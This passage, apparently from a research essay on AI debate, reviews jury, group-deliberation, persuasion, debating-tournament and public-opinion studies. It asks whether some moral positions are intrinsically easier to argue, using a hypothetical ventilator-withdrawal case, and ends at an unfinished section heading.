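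The jury experiment did not test this explanation directly. Nobody assigned jurors to argue for higher or lower awards, or compared how persuasive the two sets of arguments were to a fresh audience. The asymmetry is an inference from the direction of the shift, which could have had other causes. As the 1999 report pointed out, awards can't go below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose six jurors privately favour $50,000, $100,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $5 million. The median is $150,000, but if the jurors simply average their figures, they will award about $990,000 without anyone having made a persuasive argument. Averaging can't explain an award above every member's private figure, though, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

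Comparing the two scales is useful because a company's conduct is the same whether a jury answers in dollars or with a rating. If only one format favours severity across the board, the format is contributing to the result. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 899 people in Austin, Texas, suggests that the difficulty is in translating judgments into money. People largely agreed about which of 28 personal injury cases were worse when they used a scale from 0 to 6, but they disagreed widely when they had to set dollar amounts.

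Schkade and colleagues acknowledged that, without an independent theory of what awards should be, their data could not rule out that discussion had improved them. The experiment separates the shift from the judge's prior, but it doesn't show whether the arguments for higher awards were sounder or just easier to make.

Exxon supported the research financially while it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Evidence that juries set such awards erratically was useful to the company. Schkade and colleagues disclosed the support and stated that Exxon bore no responsibility for their analysis. The funding is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the data.

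### Equal factions, unequal chances

In mock juries for criminal cases, a faction that favours acquittal is more likely to prevail than a faction of the same size that favours conviction. Kerr and MacCoun (2012) report this in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, summarising the experiments they had reviewed in 1988. *A jury of one* describes the same pattern among jurors in the minority, where those who hold out for acquittal persuade the rest more easily than those who hold out for conviction.

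Comparing factions of equal size is a good way to control for the judge's prior, because both sides start with the same number of votes. To see how much the asymmetry can matter, suppose each of six jurors is equally likely to start on either side. About 34% of juries will begin with a majority for conviction, 34% with a majority for acquittal, and 31% with a three-three split. If majorities always win and ties always end in acquittal, 66% of juries will acquit, although the jurors had no overall lean towards acquittal. The control is imperfect because jurors can differ in confidence. If three are barely convinced of guilt and three are certain of innocence, the acquittal side could win through confidence alone.

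In their 1988 paper, MacCoun and Kerr also reported an experiment on the standard of proof. They told some mock juries to convict only if the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and others to decide by the preponderance of the evidence, the standard in most civil cases, under which the more likely account wins. The acquittal side had its advantage only under the reasonable-doubt instruction. Since the case was the same, the advantage must have come largely from what each side had to show. Under reasonable doubt, a juror arguing for conviction has to answer every good doubt, because a single one is enough to acquit.

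This resembles the rule in the 2018 version of AI debate that a single exposed flaw loses. But criminal law gives acquittal this advantage deliberately. Courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one, so a juror with a reasonable doubt is right to vote for acquittal. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the burden of proof but doesn't show that it leads juries to wrong verdicts. Most moral questions have no agreed standard of proof, so a judge who is unsure about the ventilator may treat leaving Maria's machine alone as the default without deciding to. One possible remedy is to set the burden explicitly.

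Real juries have given less consistent results than mock juries. In the laboratory, a jury that starts with two thirds or more on one side usually adopts that side's verdict, and a jury without such a majority generally acquits or fails to agree. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004) set out to test this pattern in the field in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*. A handful of field studies then found no advantage for acquittal, or an advantage for conviction. Kerr and MacCoun argued that the way these studies coded their data hid part of the advantage for acquittal. When they reanalysed three of the studies with a correction, they found that advantage, but it was weaker than in mock juries.

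Kerr and MacCoun were defending their own earlier finding, so their choice of correction deserves some caution. But their explanation for the weaker effect is plausible. Experimenters pick cases with close evidence, while the evidence in a typical real trial is more lopsided. If that is right, ease of advocacy should matter most on questions where the good reasons on each side are nearly balanced. People are likely to want help from AI debate on moral questions of that kind.

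### What a group adds to its members' bias

A natural response to biased judges is to use several and let them vote. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed research comparing individuals with groups and found that groups were sometimes more biased and sometimes less, with no general pattern. They attributed much of the difference to how a group combines its members' opinions into one decision.

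One of their measures of bias needs no answer key. Researchers give some people a piece of information that ought to be irrelevant, such as a defendant's good looks, and withhold it from others. The difference between their verdicts is the bias. If *b* is that difference for individuals and *B* is the difference for groups, the relative bias is

RB = *B* − *b*.

A positive RB means that groups are more biased than individuals. Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of voting against withdrawal, and a vivid description of Maria that adds no moral reason raises it to 60%, a bias of 10 percentage points. If five independent judges decide by majority, the chance of a verdict against withdrawal rises from 50% to 68%, so the group's bias is 18 points and RB is +8. If all five must agree to rule against withdrawal, the chance rises only from 3% to 8%, so the group's bias is about 5 points and RB is about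 −5.

The judges in this calculation never speak to each other. A majority vote amplifies any lean they share, so a panel's record will look more lopsided than the records of its judges taken singly. The measure also works only if everyone agrees that the added information is irrelevant. It is easy to agree that good looks are irrelevant in a criminal trial, but on a moral question, people may disagree about whether a detail such as Maria squeezing her daughter's hand is a distraction or a reminder of what is at stake.

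### The supply of arguments

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory in the 1970s to explain why discussion tends to make a group more extreme than its members were beforehand. They assumed that every question has a pool of arguments in circulation, and that each person knows some of them and forms an opinion from those. In a discussion, people hear arguments they hadn't thought of, and their opinions move towards the side those arguments support. How far they move depends on how persuasive the new arguments are and how many members had not already heard them.

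Suppose there are nine equally persuasive arguments about withdrawing ventilators, six against and three for. Each of three committee members knows two arguments against and one for, so each leans mildly against. If all three know the same arguments, they will learn nothing from discussion and should not change their views. If they all know different ones, everyone will hear all nine, and each member's margin against withdrawal will grow from one argument to three. The committee will then be more firmly against withdrawal than any member was at the start.

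In this theory, the balance of arguments in the pool determines which side gains from discussion. A position might have many arguments in the pool because there are many good reasons for it, because people have been defending it for centuries, or because its arguments are short and easy to remember. Researchers can count the arguments people produce and ask others to rate how persuasive they are, but the count doesn't show why a position has many arguments, and an argument rated persuasive may still be unsound.

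The theory also implies an advantage for the harder position. A judge who has heard the familiar arguments many times has already included them in their prior, so repeating them in a debate should change little, while a good argument for the unfamiliar position is new and could change a lot. An intuitive position could therefore win most of its debates because judges already believed it, yet shift their views less during the debate than its opponent does. This helps the harder position in practice only if debaters can think of the unfamiliar arguments. In the essays compared in *Argument Collapse*, language models rarely produced a main argument that nobody else had used, which suggests that debaters often won't think of them.

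Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that exchanging arguments and learning where other members stand both contribute to group shifts, but that exchanging arguments contributes more. Schkade and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's views became more extreme after exposure to other people's opinions without discussion. The judge of an AI debate usually has no fellow judges, so only the part of the shift that comes from arguments should carry over.

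### Groups that judge dilemmas together

In experiments on moral dilemmas, discussion has helped the side willing to sacrifice someone, which suggests that vivid victims are not always an advantage to the side that refuses. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2021) had groups of four or five people judge cases in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number. People judged each case privately, then discussed it and reached a joint verdict, then judged it privately again. The joint verdicts were more utilitarian than the private ones, meaning that groups were more willing to accept the rule-breaking when it led to a better result overall. The team ran the experiment once face to face and once online, as Keshmirian (2021) describes in her doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*.

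The second private judgment is the most informative part of the design because it shows whether discussion persuaded people. Private judgments did not move toward the joint verdict, so people went along with a verdict they did not necessarily accept. The utilitarian side therefore did better in the joint verdicts without being easier to argue. An experimenter who recorded only the first private judgments and the joint verdicts would have wrongly concluded that it was easier to argue.

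Keshmirian and colleagues also found that people were less stressed after judging dilemmas together than after judging them alone. They proposed that sharing a decision makes it less upsetting to endorse a harmful act. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* tested whether groups care less about breaking rules. Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for five might be respecting a rule against killing, giving little weight to the numbers, or preferring to do nothing. The study used a statistical model to separate these tendencies. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but equally sensitive to moral norms and equally averse to acting.

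This result fits badly with the idea that groups merely become comfortable with breaking rules. Groups may shift because outcomes are easy to talk about. Anyone can point out that five deaths are worse than one, and nobody can dispute the arithmetic, but it may be harder to explain what is wrong with using a person as a means to save others. The researchers did not compare the arguments people made, so this is a guess. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of language models shift in the same direction, though apparently for different reasons.

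For the ventilator case, these results suggest that a hospital ethics committee might approve withdrawal more readily than its members would individually. They don't show which answer is right, or that a single judge who reads a debate would shift in the same way.

### A strong argument for an unwelcome conclusion

Other researchers have given a single text to people reading alone. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene published an experiment that appeared to show that a good argument can overcome a strong intuition if the reader has time to think. Participants read a story about Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister who choose to sleep together. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues had written the story to rule out the usual practical objections, such as harm to anybody. Participants then read an argument that Mark and Julie had done nothing wrong.

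Half the participants read a strong argument that people feel disgust at incest because it tends to produce children with birth defects, and that this is no reason to condemn siblings who used contraception. The other half read a weak argument that the siblings' act added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants had to answer immediately, while others had to wait two minutes. Those who read the strong argument judged the siblings less harshly than those who read the weak one, but only if they had to wait.

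The experiment had 142 participants from a Harvard study pool. The interaction between argument strength and time had a partial eta squared of 0.04, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Even an effect this small would have been encouraging for AI debate, because it would have meant that a judge who dislikes a conclusion can still tell good reasons for it from bad ones if given a little time.

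Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, repeated the experiment with 347 students at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and didn't find the effect. They chose the sample size to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as the original. Students rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

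| Time to reflect | Mean rating after the weak argument | Mean rating after the strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The strong argument raised ratings by about a seventh of a point in both conditions, which was not statistically significant, and the extra time did not increase its effect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports this experiment and a second replication on 717 students. In this larger sample, the strong argument had a significant but very small effect, and time to reflect again made no difference.

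Herec and colleagues suspected that their students were less liberal than the Harvard participants, who had judged the siblings less harshly on average. In the Czech sample, 226 of the 347 students chose one of the two lowest ratings. People with such firm views may be unusually hard to persuade, and Herec and colleagues recommended that future experiments use a less controversial topic. The original effect may also have been a fluke. Either way, a sound argument for a position most people find repugnant may be hardly more persuasive than a silly one, at least when people read for only a few minutes.

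This design answers a narrower question than the one that matters for AI debate. It isolates the effect of argument quality, because random assignment should even out differences in prior belief, and both arguments defend the same conclusion, so its soundness can't explain any difference between them. But no participant read a case against Mark and Julie, and nobody measured opinions before and after the argument. The low ratings could reflect what the students already believed, and they don't show how hard it would be to defend the siblings against a competent opponent.

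### Whether thinking longer favours one side

The 2012 paper was part of a debate about Greene's theory that, in moral judgment, quick emotional reactions tend to support rules such as the one against killing, while slow reasoning tends to support whatever produces the best outcome. If the theory were true, a hurried judge would favour Maria, and more time would systematically help the case for withdrawal.

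*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined the published experiments that tried to change how carefully people think about sacrificial dilemmas. Some experiments made participants answer quickly or perform a distracting task, while others encouraged them to reflect. Across 68 effects and 14,003 participants, careful thinking shifted judgments slightly in the direction Greene predicted, but the shift was not statistically significant, even in the dilemmas best suited to testing the theory, in which someone has to harm another person directly.

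What people think about may matter more than how long they take. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which some participants were asked to think about the reasons for their choices and others to rely on intuition. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, regardless of how much time they spent, but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity to consequences.

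The intuitive position in a moral debate is therefore not necessarily the one that depends on hasty thinking. A judge who reflected on the ventilator case might find better reasons for keeping the promise to Maria. Participants in these experiments also had only their own thoughts to work with, whereas in a debate an opponent can raise a consideration that the judge would never have come up with alone.

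### Stories, arguments and donations

Vividness is easier to study when the conclusion stays the same and only its presentation changes. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) used this design in four online experiments, reported in *Engaging Charitable Giving*. Participants read philosophical arguments for giving to charity, a story about a child whose life had improved thanks to donations, both, or a control text such as a passage from a school physics book. They then answered questions about their attitudes to giving and how much they would give.

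The stories motivated giving, but the arguments did not. Schwitzgebel summarised the result in the title of a 2022 blog post, *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments*. *Narrative but not philosophical argument motivates giving* quotes an early report of the work, which concluded only that "one common type of philosophical argument has little if any influence".

The comparison with a control text accounts for the judge's prior, since people who already favoured charity were equally likely to end up in any group. Whether people ought to give to charity doesn't depend on whether they have just read a story or an argument, so the difference between the two texts' effects must come from how well they persuade, not from the soundness of the conclusion. Among the experiments on readers, this is about the cleanest demonstration of the effect of vividness.

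In the charity experiments, the child's story and the argument both favor giving, so these experiments compare two ways of defending one position rather than two opposing positions. The difference they found matters for AI debate only if one side has better stories available than the other, as the side against withdrawal does with Maria. None of the experiments included a touching story in favor of people keeping their money.

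The measure also differs from a verdict, because somebody can be convinced that they ought to give and still not feel like giving. A story might mainly help people feel like giving. That feeling would matter less to a judge, who only has to say which side is right. The attitude questions partly address this, but they are about charity in general, and a judge in a debate would have to choose between two specific answers.

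### Looking for an argument that works

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether the arguments had failed because the researchers had written them badly, so they held a contest, described in Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity*. Entries had to be fairly dry and could not rely heavily on narrative or emotion. They planned to test 20 of the most promising entries against a control text. As the article's title indicates, they found an argument that worked.

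The winning entry, by the philosophers Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, was about trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Lindauer and Singer pointed out that a $25 donation could prevent somebody from going blind, asked readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight, and argued that a child in a poor country must matter at least a thousandth as much. The argument is only a few sentences long and has no named victim, but it makes the reader imagine one. Its success therefore suggests that an argument does better when it includes some of what makes stories effective, but doesn't show that an abstract argument can be as persuasive as a story.

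Lindauer, Singer and others had already found in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* that a rational appeal increased donations. The appeal used Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people agree that they would have to wade in and save the child even if it ruined their clothes, and Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference. The researchers added an explanation of why people evolved to care less about distant strangers, similar in style to the strong argument about Mark and Julie. The appeal's effect did not differ significantly from that of a well-tested emotional appeal with a picture of a child. This doesn't show that the two appeals are equally effective, but the increase in donations counts against the view that arguments never move donors.

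More recent work supports the same conclusion. In October 2025, Schwitzgebel and Kirstan Brodie presented *Philosophical Arguments Can Boost Charitable Giving* (announced by Bauer, 2025, in *Talk*, a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog). The title is almost the opposite of what Schwitzgebel had concluded three years earlier, and the change came from finding better arguments.

Training by debate is more like the contest than like the first four experiments, because a model in training also tries many arguments and keeps the ones that win. A position could therefore do well in AI debate even if an average argument for it fails. Extensive search might find a short, effective case for withdrawal that nobody has thought of yet. But it would also find better ways of describing Maria, and the donation experiments don't show which side would gain more, because each included only one side.

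### A class on eating meat

Because reading a page online is a poor substitute for studying a question, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer ran an experiment, published in 2020, in ordinary university classes. They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses to a class on the ethics of eating meat or a control class on charitable giving. Students read a philosophy article on their topic, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic in a small group.

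Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the control group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of meal-sized purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the control group.

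These are large changes compared with a seventh of a point on a seven-point scale. The conclusion was inconvenient for most of the students, who ate meat, and the case for it takes longer to explain than a story about a child. An hour or so of reading and discussion may give such a case a fair chance when two minutes does not. But the experiments differ in too many ways to conclude that the extra time caused the larger changes. Many students probably already had doubts about factory farming, whereas few people doubt that incest is wrong. A teaching assistant led the discussion, so students may also have felt some pressure to agree.

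The video could also have caused the effect, since footage of factory farms is about as vivid as any material in a moral debate. In a follow-up with 730 students, the same researchers gave everyone James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" to read and discuss, and showed only half of them a film with factory-farm footage. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions or their willingness to pledge to avoid such meat for a day.

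The follow-up is the best evidence so far that vividness can lose its advantage when people also get a good argument and time to discuss it. The 2020 control group and the opinions measured before the second class account for students' prior beliefs, and comparing students who did and did not see the film holds the position constant. But neither class included an equally skilled advocate for eating meat. With one, the students might have heard that meat matters to family life and tradition, or that animals don't have interests of the relevant kind, and the researchers could have measured which side persuaded more students. Without that comparison, the shift of 14 to 17 percentage points could mean that the case against factory farming is easy to argue, that it is sound, or both.

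## Records from debating tournaments and opinion surveys

The students who discussed eating meat never heard a skilled speaker defend it, whereas at a debating tournament both sides have an advocate. Organisers set a statement to debate, called a motion, and tell one team to defend it (the affirmative) and another to oppose it (the negative), whatever the speakers believe. Many pairs of teams debate the same motion at the same time, so organisers can count how often each side wins. Teams don't swap sides and repeat the debate, but tournaments often match teams with similar records, so the skill on each side should roughly even out over enough debates.

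### Counting wins and vetoes

Many tournaments use a program called Tabbycat, which also tests whether each motion was balanced. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* give the method. The test assumes that affirmative and negative teams won equally often, then measures how far the results depart from an even split. If affirmative teams won *A* debates and negative teams won *N*, the chi-squared statistic is

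χ² = (*A* − *N*)² / (*A* + *N*).

The test statistic for a balanced motion would exceed 2.71 about 10% of the time, 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.83 about 0.1% of the time. Tabbycat grades each motion by the strictest of these levels at which the test rejects balance.

One motion at Australs, the Australasian university championships, was that "we should never prosecute individuals with low intellectual functioning". Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2018) list three affirmative wins and ten negative wins, which gives a χ² of 3.77, so the motion counts as imbalanced at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. The word "never" probably hurt the affirmative teams, because they had to oppose prosecution in every case, even that of a killer who understood what he was doing, while the negative teams needed only one kind of case in which prosecution seemed right.

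Vetoes at Australs also indicate which side teams expected to be harder to argue. Organisers announce three motions for each round, and each team vetoes the one it would least like to argue from its assigned side. The teams then debate a motion that neither has vetoed. Tabbycat applies the same test to these vetoes, treating them as forecasts of difficulty. Of the 45 affirmative teams, 27 vetoed the prosecution motion, compared with 3 negative teams. That gives a χ² of 19.2, and a balanced motion would produce a value at least that high less than once in 10,000 times.

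Teams' expectations about a motion can also differ from the results. One motion in Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2015) concerned isolated communities with a deep-rooted problem of domestic violence, and called for the permanent removal of men who abuse their partners. Negative teams had to argue for letting some of these men stay or return. Of the 39 negative teams, 27 vetoed the motion, compared with 4 affirmative teams (χ² = 17.1), but each side won two of the four debates held on it.

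| Motion | Wins, affirmative to negative | Vetoes, affirmative to negative |
|---|---|---|
| Never prosecute people with low intellectual functioning (2018) | 3 to 10 | 27 to 3 |
| Ban IVF for women over 50 (2018) | 2 to 9 | 24 to 7 |
| A religious leader should focus on members' behaviour, not on wider society (2018) | 12 to 10 | 3 to 20 |
| Remove abusive men from secluded communities (2015) | 2 to 2 | 4 to 27 |
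| Regret Iraq's offer of money to citizens who kill terrorist militants (2015) | 4 to 10 | 4 to 22 |

### What the counts can and cannot show

Four debates are too few to show that the motion about abusive men was balanced. If the negative side's true win rate were only 20%, four debates would still split two-two 15% of the time. The thirteen debates on the prosecution motion are compatible with a true affirmative win rate anywhere from 5% to 54%. Asian Bridge's *Motion Statistics* (2025) has an even smaller sample for a motion on whether rich democracies should put their own poor before foreign aid, with one win for the side in favour and two for the side against.

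Tabbycat's grades are also easy to misread because they depend on the number of debates as well as on how lopsided the results were. In 2015, teams debated whether university trustees should be personally liable for sexual crimes between students. The affirmative won 8 of 26 debates (31%), and the motion failed Tabbycat's balance test at the 5% level. The prosecution motion got a milder grade, even though the affirmative won only 23% of its debates, because fewer teams debated it.

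Vetoes change which teams appear in the record. The four negative teams that debated removing abusive men came from the 12 that had not vetoed the motion. Perhaps those teams had thought of a good case, for example that victims will stop reporting abuse if a report means losing a father or a wage earner for good. If three in ten teams know a case that wins half the time and the rest would nearly always lose, vetoes could leave only the first group in the record, and the motion would look balanced. Vetoes could also leave weaker teams in the record, since an inexperienced team may keep a motion because it hasn't noticed how hard its side is.

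The veto counts draw on more data, because every team casts a veto, but a veto only shows that a team liked one motion less than two others. In the round with the motion about religious leaders, 36 of the 45 affirmative teams vetoed a different motion, which would have let businesses refuse customers on religious grounds. That left few affirmative vetoes, so the split on religious leaders, 3 affirmative vetoes to 20 negative, may reflect the other motions in the round more than the motion itself. Teams may also veto a motion because they find their side of it distasteful. They can also be wrong, as they seem to have been about Iraq's payments, where the side that vetoed the motion far more often won 10 of 14 debates.

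The preliminary rounds of the two tournaments had 48 motions in total. On 29, the side that cast more vetoes also lost more debates. On 13 it won more, and the other six were tied on vetoes or wins. Teams can therefore forecast difficulty better than chance, but not reliably. The wins alone are weaker evidence that motions differ. Of the 33 motions with at least ten debates, six failed a test for balance at the 10% level or a stricter one, when luck alone would produce about three. Because organisers try to choose fair motions, positions that are very hard to defend seldom appear in these records.

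The world championships avoid the problem of vetoes by giving everyone the same motion. Each debate has four teams, two on each side, which receive 3, 2, 1 or 0 points according to their rank, so the average is 1.5. WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023) cover 64 debates on each motion in the preliminary rounds. On whether an average person today should prefer to be immortal, teams in favour averaged 1.31 points and teams against averaged 1.69. If the sides were equally easy to argue, a gap that large would occur about 2% of the time. Ease of argument can also be unequal on questions that are not mainly moral. The widest gap of the tournament, 1.08 to 1.92, was on whether friendlier ties with China are in Taiwan's interest, which is mostly a question of strategy.

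Kobayashi (2022) looked for the reasons behind such gaps in 540 debates on 24 motions at six English-language tournaments for Japanese high schools. He studied the content of the motions with the most unequal results and identified four traits that could partly explain why the affirmative side found them hard, then drew up five considerations for people who choose motions. But each motion had an average of only 22 or 23 debates, so some lopsided results will be due to luck, and a reader who knows which side lost can usually find a reason for it. A stronger test would use the four traits to predict the results of new motions.

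### Hard sides and sympathetic judges

At the world championships in Chennai, the motion for the round of 32 was that Japan should shame its soldiers who served in the Second World War, including those who committed no war crimes. Buckley and Taylor, in *The 'Fairness Principle' in Debating*, report that six of the nine top-ranked teams were eliminated in that round and that the teams opposing the motion overwhelmingly advanced, despite their rankings. They conclude that the motion was far harder to defend than to oppose.

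Such a round always eliminates half the teams. If rankings were unrelated to results, six or more of the top nine would be eliminated a little over one time in five. Higher-ranked teams are more likely to win, so the result is more surprising than that, but the better evidence is that most of the winners argued the same side. Still, there were only eight debates, all on the same motion and probably with similar judges. Buckley and Taylor use the case to argue that judges should adjust their decisions for the "degree of difficulty" each team faced.

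Buckley and Taylor explain how motions that are hard for one side get chosen. The people who set motions are excellent debaters, and after discussing a motion at length they can usually see a good case on both sides. But teams have only 15 minutes to prepare, and Buckley and Taylor observe that a case someone could build in days or weeks may be "near to impossible" in that time. A side's losing record may therefore mean only that its good arguments take a long time to find. An AI debater might find them faster, but it would still have to explain them within the word limit.

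Judges' convictions can also make a side hard to argue. In a 2009 essay for the Monash Debating Review, the debater and coach Eusebius McKaiser argued that international debating favours liberalism on social and moral motions. By liberalism he meant John Stuart Mill's view that the state should leave people to live as they choose unless they harm others. He wrote that most debaters and judges share this view, so they demand more proof of conservative positions without noticing. He thought the two sides had roughly equal chances on economic motions, which feel less personal.

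McKaiser distinguished logically sound arguments from those an audience finds persuasive, using an example from his coaching in Qatar. He asked students to debate whether their country should legalise homosexuality. A student assigned to oppose the motion was delighted, and one assigned to defend it groaned. Another student told him that her school had debated legalising prostitution "in the West", because nobody could have won the case for legalising it in the Middle East. In front of McKaiser's usual judges in Oxford, the side arguing for legalisation would probably have had the advantage. Ease of advocacy therefore has to be defined for a given judge, since the same argument can be easy to make in one place and nearly hopeless in another.

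McKaiser gave no win counts. Some of the Australs results fit his claim. The affirmative won only 2 of 11 debates on banning IVF for women over 50, and 5 of 18 on exempting religious employers from discrimination law. Other results don't fit it well. On a motion that progressives should campaign for polygamous marriage, the liberal side won 15 debates and lost 13. Anyone can find a few motions to support either view, so a proper test would have people classify every motion as liberal or conservative without seeing the results.

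Even then, a liberal advantage could have several causes. Tournaments don't ask judges for a verdict before the debate, so nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from the judges' existing beliefs and how much from the persuasiveness of the liberal arguments. McKaiser suggested that debating itself could be another cause. It teaches people to treat every conviction as open to question, whereas a conservative moral code may depend partly on treating some questions as closed, so a student who defends such a code by argument has already given up some of it.

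### Separating arguments from delivery

Delivery may also explain a lopsided record. In the same issue of the *Monash Debating Review*, the former world champion Andy Hume wrote that top-level judges had largely stopped treating delivery as a deciding factor. It may sway ordinary audiences more. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the strength of each side's arguments from the style of its speakers in 118 public debates run by Intelligence Squared U.S.

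In these debates, teams of experts argue about policy before a live audience, which votes before and after. The side that gains more votes between the two votes wins. This rule accounts for what the audience believed beforehand, which the tournament records do not. The researchers used a program to divide each transcript into about 14 topics. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, one topic was the execution of innocent people. Their model treats each topic as either strong or weak for each side. Without being given these strengths, it learns from debates with known winners how the wording of an argument relates to the strength of its topic. It then infers the strengths in a new debate and predicts the winner.

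The model predicted the winner in 73.7% of debates. A comparison model that used the same features of language, such as pronouns, emotional words and questions, but not topic strengths, was right in 66.1%, a difference of nine debates. In the model, about half of the topics were strong for one side and weak for the other, and 31% were strong for both. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61% of the time, compared with 54% for losers.

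"Strong" here means only that a topic is correlated with winning. The execution of innocent people might help abolitionists because it is a very good reason to end the death penalty or because it is upsetting to think about, and Wang and colleagues had no measure that could distinguish these explanations. The model also does not fully separate strength from style, because it has to estimate a new topic's strength from how people talk about it. For example, stronger topics were correlated with more uses of "we" and more negative emotion.

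As a check, three people who did not know the results read the arguments in 20 debates and rated how strong each topic was. They rated 44% of topics as strong for the winners and 30% as strong for the losers, but their agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also read the arguments as the speakers had made them, so a skilled speaker could have made a weak topic look strong. Having the teams swap sides would show whether the execution of innocents remained a strong topic when the other team raised it.

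### Which positions gain ground

If one side of a moral issue is only slightly easier to argue, the advantage would be hard to detect in 13 tournament debates, but it could matter a great deal if people had the same argument millions of times. Researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have used this idea to explain why public opinion changes quickly on some moral issues and hardly at all on others. In 2019, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues applied it to 74 issues in American surveys from 1972 to 2016.

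The researchers start from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral arguments into a few kinds. Nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, and later versions of the work add liberty. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal to conservatives but much less to liberals. On most issues, one position is easier to justify with the arguments that nearly everyone responds to. The researchers call this the position's argument advantage and predict that the position will gain support over time among both liberals and conservatives.

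Suppose half of all liberals and half of all conservatives hold the position with the advantage, and everyone hears an argument for the view of one randomly chosen person. Among 100 liberals, 25 opponents will hear an argument for the position, and if 20% of them change their minds, it gains five people. Another 25 supporters will hear an argument against it, but that argument is less likely to move a liberal, so perhaps only two or three switch. Among 100 conservatives, both kinds of argument work equally well, so five switch each way. Because the position has gained a little among liberals, conservatives hear it defended slightly more often in the next round, and their support starts to rise too.

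Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, write the model as two equations. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged position, *q* the share of liberals in the population, and *p* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* the position's overall support. In each time step,

change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

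change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

where *d* is the chance of hearing an argument, *s* is the chance that an argument for a different view succeeds, and *a* is the size of the advantage, from just above 0 to 1. A larger advantage or a larger share of liberals makes opinion move faster. Arguments can fail nearly every time and still move the whole population eventually, as long as they fail slightly less often in one direction.

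The researchers measure the advantage by first asking people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. They then show them a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights". People tick the ones that justify their own answer and, separately, the ones an opponent would use. If 60% tick an argument for one position and 20% tick it for the other, that argument contributes 0.4. The score is the average over all the widely accepted kinds of argument and can run from −1 to 1.

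In the American data, positions with a larger advantage gained support faster. Nautilus quotes the researchers as explaining that support for gay rights, gender equality and racial equality grew quickly because harm and fairness clearly favour one side, while the balance is less clear on abortion, affirmative action and suicide. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says that euthanasia and a ban on pornography also have powerful arguments on both sides, so opinion on them moves more slowly.

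The 2025 test extended the work to 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.87 for ten issues from one set of surveys, 0.54 for 15 issues from another, and 0.63 across all the available data. Opinion also moved faster toward the position with the advantage in societies that rely more on considerations of harm and fairness.

| Position | Argument advantage | Change in log odds per decade |
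|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Euthanasia can be justified | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | 0.14 |

A change of 0.64 means that the ratio of people who accept homosexuality to people who don't nearly doubled every ten years. The last two rows don't fit the theory. Support for immigrants' rights fell although the arguments favoured them, perhaps because the number of migrants rose and people worried about the economic effects, which the theory doesn't account for. Acceptance of beating children rose slightly although the arguments were against it.

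The correlations don't establish that arguments caused the change. Strimling and colleagues mention a rival theory, that as societies grow richer and more secure, people care less about order and more about individual rights. They also found a correlation of −0.65 between opinion change and a position's advantage in arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, so the positions that gained ground were mostly ones that tradition and authority counted against. A general decline in respect for tradition could produce a similar pattern even if arguments about harm never changed anyone's mind.

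The researchers also compared recent measurements of the arguments with opinion data from earlier decades. If people came to see gay marriage as a matter of fairness only after it had become popular, the score would partly reflect the change it is supposed to explain. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether the scores are stable over time.

### Forecasting opinion before the survey

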